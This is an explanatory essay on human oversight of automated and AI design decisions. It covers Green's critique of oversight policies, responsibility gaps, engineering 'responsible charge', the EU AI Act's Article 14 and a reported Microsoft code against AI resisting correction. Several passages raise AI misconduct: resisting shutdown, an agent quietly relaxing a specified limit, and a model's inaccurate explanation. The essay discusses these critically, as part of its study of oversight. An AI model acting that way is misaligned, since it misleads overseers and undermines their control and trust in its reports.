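In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies on how governments may use algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to overrule the software, and some require meaningful human involvement. Green argues that all of them rely on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong and correct it without adding mistakes of their own, which research suggests people do badly.

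Green thinks ineffective human oversight policies do harm, because the promise of a human check lets an agency adopt a faulty algorithm that it could not otherwise defend. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the decision. Green would require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. Both would then go to public review.

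Green's cases are mostly decisions about people, such as who stays in jail before trial. An engineer, by contrast, can test a bracket in a rig, which will reveal some errors even if the reviewer wasn't paying attention. But the rig tests only strength. It can't show that the chosen design costs too much for each kilogram it saves, so Green's argument applies fully to the trade-off between mass and cost.

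Defenders of oversight can answer that a company can design and test reviewing well, like any other task. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tried this with 199 people who used suggestions from a simulated AI to reduce the carbohydrates in meals while keeping the flavour. Some participants had to decide before they saw the suggestion, wait for it or ask for it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who immediately got a suggestion with an explanation, although they tended to dislike the designs that helped most. For the brackets, the reviewer could choose from B, C and D before learning which one the system recommends.

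A company can also measure how attentive its reviewers are by mixing known bad designs into their queue, much as airports project images of fake weapons into baggage scans. The test needs enough cases, because a reviewer who catches only 80% of bad designs still has an 11% chance of catching all of ten planted ones, but only about a 1% chance of catching all of 20. Planted errors work for dominated brackets and impossible stresses but less well for trade-offs, because the company has to know how much of one objective is worth giving up for another before it can say that approving C was a mistake.

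Both sides ask for evidence that oversight works, but they disagree about what a company may assume until it has that evidence. Green has the better argument here, because a company that has never tested its reviewers has no grounds for counting them as a safeguard.

### Who answers for the choice

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. People are normally responsible for what a machine does because they control it and can predict its behaviour. If a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its maker and its operator may both have too little control to deserve the blame.

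A fixed selection rule creates no such gap, because whoever adopted cost + 200 × mass could work out in advance which bracket it would pick from any list. The gap is more plausible for TurboAgent, because no person chose its weights. But somebody decided to let a language model set them, and could have fixed them instead. In design, the gap usually results from how a company set up the system, so the company can close it.

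Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for keeping people responsible:

- **Tracking:** The system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the situation.
- **Tracing:** At least one person who designed or operates the system understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for the results.

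Entropy weights fail the tracking condition because they give the same bracket for a spacecraft and a family car. A weight guessed by a language model fails the tracing condition if nobody in the company knows about it. Neither condition requires a person to pick every bracket. A chief engineer who sets $200 per kilogram for one vehicle, understands the consequences and changes the figure when the vehicle changes could meet both conditions, but an approver who sees only C may not meet either.

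People can also dispute who is responsible for a setting. Dobbe and colleagues discuss a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's face-recognition software to compare members of Congress with arrest photos. The software produced false matches, 40% of them for people of colour. Amazon replied that the testers had set the confidence threshold lower than it recommended for such a task. A company that accepts a design tool's default weights could have the same dispute with its software supplier.

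Professional engineering has an older standard for human oversight. In the United States, a licensed engineer must be in "responsible charge" of work that the licensing laws cover. The model law published by the national council of state licensing boards defines this as "direct control and personal supervision". The National Society of Professional Engineers adds that the engineer must take part from start to finish, and that reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them doesn't count. By that standard, even careful approval of a finished bracket is not enough.

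Engineering bodies have applied the same duty to AI. The society's ethics board considered the case of an engineer who used AI to draft plans and checked them only superficially. The plans contained wrong dimensions and lacked required safety features. The board found nothing unethical in using the tool, but concluded that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge. The American Society of Civil Engineers holds that AI can't be held accountable or replace an engineer's professional judgement.

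These rules mostly protect the users of buildings and public works. Many states exempt engineers who design products for the manufacturer that employs them, so a car maker could let software choose its brackets without involving a licensed engineer.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law approaches oversight through the system instead of the engineer. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the text of the AI Act's provision on human oversight, the makers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

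- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most systems, the law does not require a person to make or confirm each decision. It also does not explicitly require the system to display rejected alternatives. There is a good argument that it should, because nobody can interpret a recommendation of C correctly without knowing roughly how much a kilogram had to be worth for C to be chosen. The provision on automation bias is weaker than it may appear, because the radiologists might have made the same mistakes even if they had known about the bias.

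Most design software is probably outside the article. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is such a product itself, if that product requires third-party assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a safety component as something that is, or is meant to be, part of the product. A program that selects a bracket stays in the engineering office, so on this reading it isn't part of the car, even if people could be hurt when the bracket breaks. TurboAgent would be outside the article for the same reason. However, the guidelines' chapter on products doesn't discuss design software, so regulators could take another view. Either way, the carmaker remains subject to the safety rules for cars.

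An optimiser inside a product can be a safety component even if its purpose is not safety. In one of the guidelines' examples, AI software saves energy by adjusting how a household appliance burns gas. The software is a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or a build-up of carbon monoxide. Software that only schedules the heating is not a safety component if the worst result of a failure is a cold room or a higher bill.

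An AI radiotherapy planner would probably be high-risk under the EU AI Act, because planning software is itself a medical device and normally needs third-party assessment. It is the clearest case among the design systems discussed so far. The Act also lists specific high-risk uses, including some in employment, so a courier dispatch system might qualify if it assigned orders according to each courier's past behaviour.

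None of these systems has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to products. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

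The amendment also narrows the rules. Software that only optimises performance or automates a task does not have a safety function, although the rules can still cover it if its failure is dangerous. AI in machinery moves to the separate machinery regulation, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements by August 2028. A maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the rules apply can keep selling that model unchanged without meeting them.

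### Microsoft's draft code

Some companies are writing their own rules. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models that ranks human control above finishing a task. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the models must never resist correction or shutdown and must treat any violation of the code as a failure. The company asked for six weeks of public comment and plans to train later models on the result. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft is meant to guide development from 2027.

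Suppose an engineer asks a design agent for a bracket under 1.9 kg, but no candidate is that light. An agent that follows this principle should report that it has failed rather than quietly relax the limit or the strength requirement. The principle protects what people have specified but helps much less with what they left open, because an agent that picks candidate C based on a trade-off nobody set has neither resisted correction nor broken a limit.

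### The case against requiring a human choice

If one engineer had to select every design and spent ten minutes on each, 40 designs a day would take six hours and 40 minutes. Wang's doubts about pausing for human input are strongest for decisions made this often.

Selection by a person would also be less consistent. Experts can disagree, as the two oncologists who ranked cervical cancer plans did, and the same engineer may choose differently on different days. Fixing a price in advance protects against favouritism, but a person who selects after seeing the suppliers' names can undo that protection.

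A reviewer with little real control may be there mainly to take the blame and so protect the company and its technology. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided years earlier not to charge the company. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber for assessing the risks inadequately and supervising its drivers poorly. The driver was at fault, but the company had asked her to monitor a machine that rarely needed intervention, a job people are known to do badly.

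These objections count against requiring a person everywhere, but they don't settle where a person should choose. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, argues that we can't settle this by looking at the stakes, since people already let software trade stocks and drive cars. He looks instead at whether the choice has a right answer. Like Chang, he thinks that people who hand over a hard choice give up some of their power to decide who they are. One of his examples is whether a company is committed to teamwork or to individual efficiency, which is similar to choosing between two office layouts.

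The AI Act, by contrast, is concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it would not normally cover an office layout. Both tests are useful because they protect different things. A potentially unsafe blade needs a check by a competent person even if every trade-off has an exact price, and a harmless office layout may need approval from someone with the authority to commit the company. Routine brackets with an agreed price per kilogram do not need either review individually. For such parts, it is better for a company to name the person who set the price than to have someone else approve hundreds of designs without the time to reject any.

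### What a selection record should contain

Whichever arrangement a company uses, someone may later have to find out why it built a particular design. A record for bracket C could look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Objectives and limits | Mass and cost; required strength; approved by the project engineer |
| The front | Mass, cost and geometry file of A to E |
| Designs removed earlier | F, dominated by B and C; any design that missed a limit, and by how much |
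| Weights | Equal, scaled over 2–6 kg and $200–900, or $175 per kilogram |
| Who or what set them | Software default; nobody reviewed it |
| Nearest rejected alternatives | B at $267 per kilogram saved; D, which would have saved $120 for 1 kg more |
| Review | Reviewer's name, designs shown, time spent, decision and reason |

Along with the weights, the record should include the scale they are based on and the trade-offs they imply in ordinary units. If the weights change during a run, as TurboAgent's do, the record should include every version and the time of each change. It should also include scores for the final candidates under one fixed set of weights, so that readers don't mistake a change of weights for a better design.

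When a language model makes the choice, the record also needs the model's version, its full instructions, its written explanation and the order in which it received the options, since the first option has an advantage. The explanation can't replace the figures because it can be wrong, as TurboAgent's was about stress.

The rejected designs need too little storage to justify leaving them out. Project Discover's 10,000 office layouts, with all their variables and scores, would take up about 4 megabytes, less than many photographs.

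If the buyer complains two years later that C is too heavy, an investigator can recalculate the choice with the buyer's real price. At $300 per kilogram, the choice would have been B. The record also shows that the $175 price was a default and whether the reviewer ever saw B. If several hundred records in a row show the default price, no rejections and reviews of a few seconds each, the company should stop saying that its engineers chose those designs.
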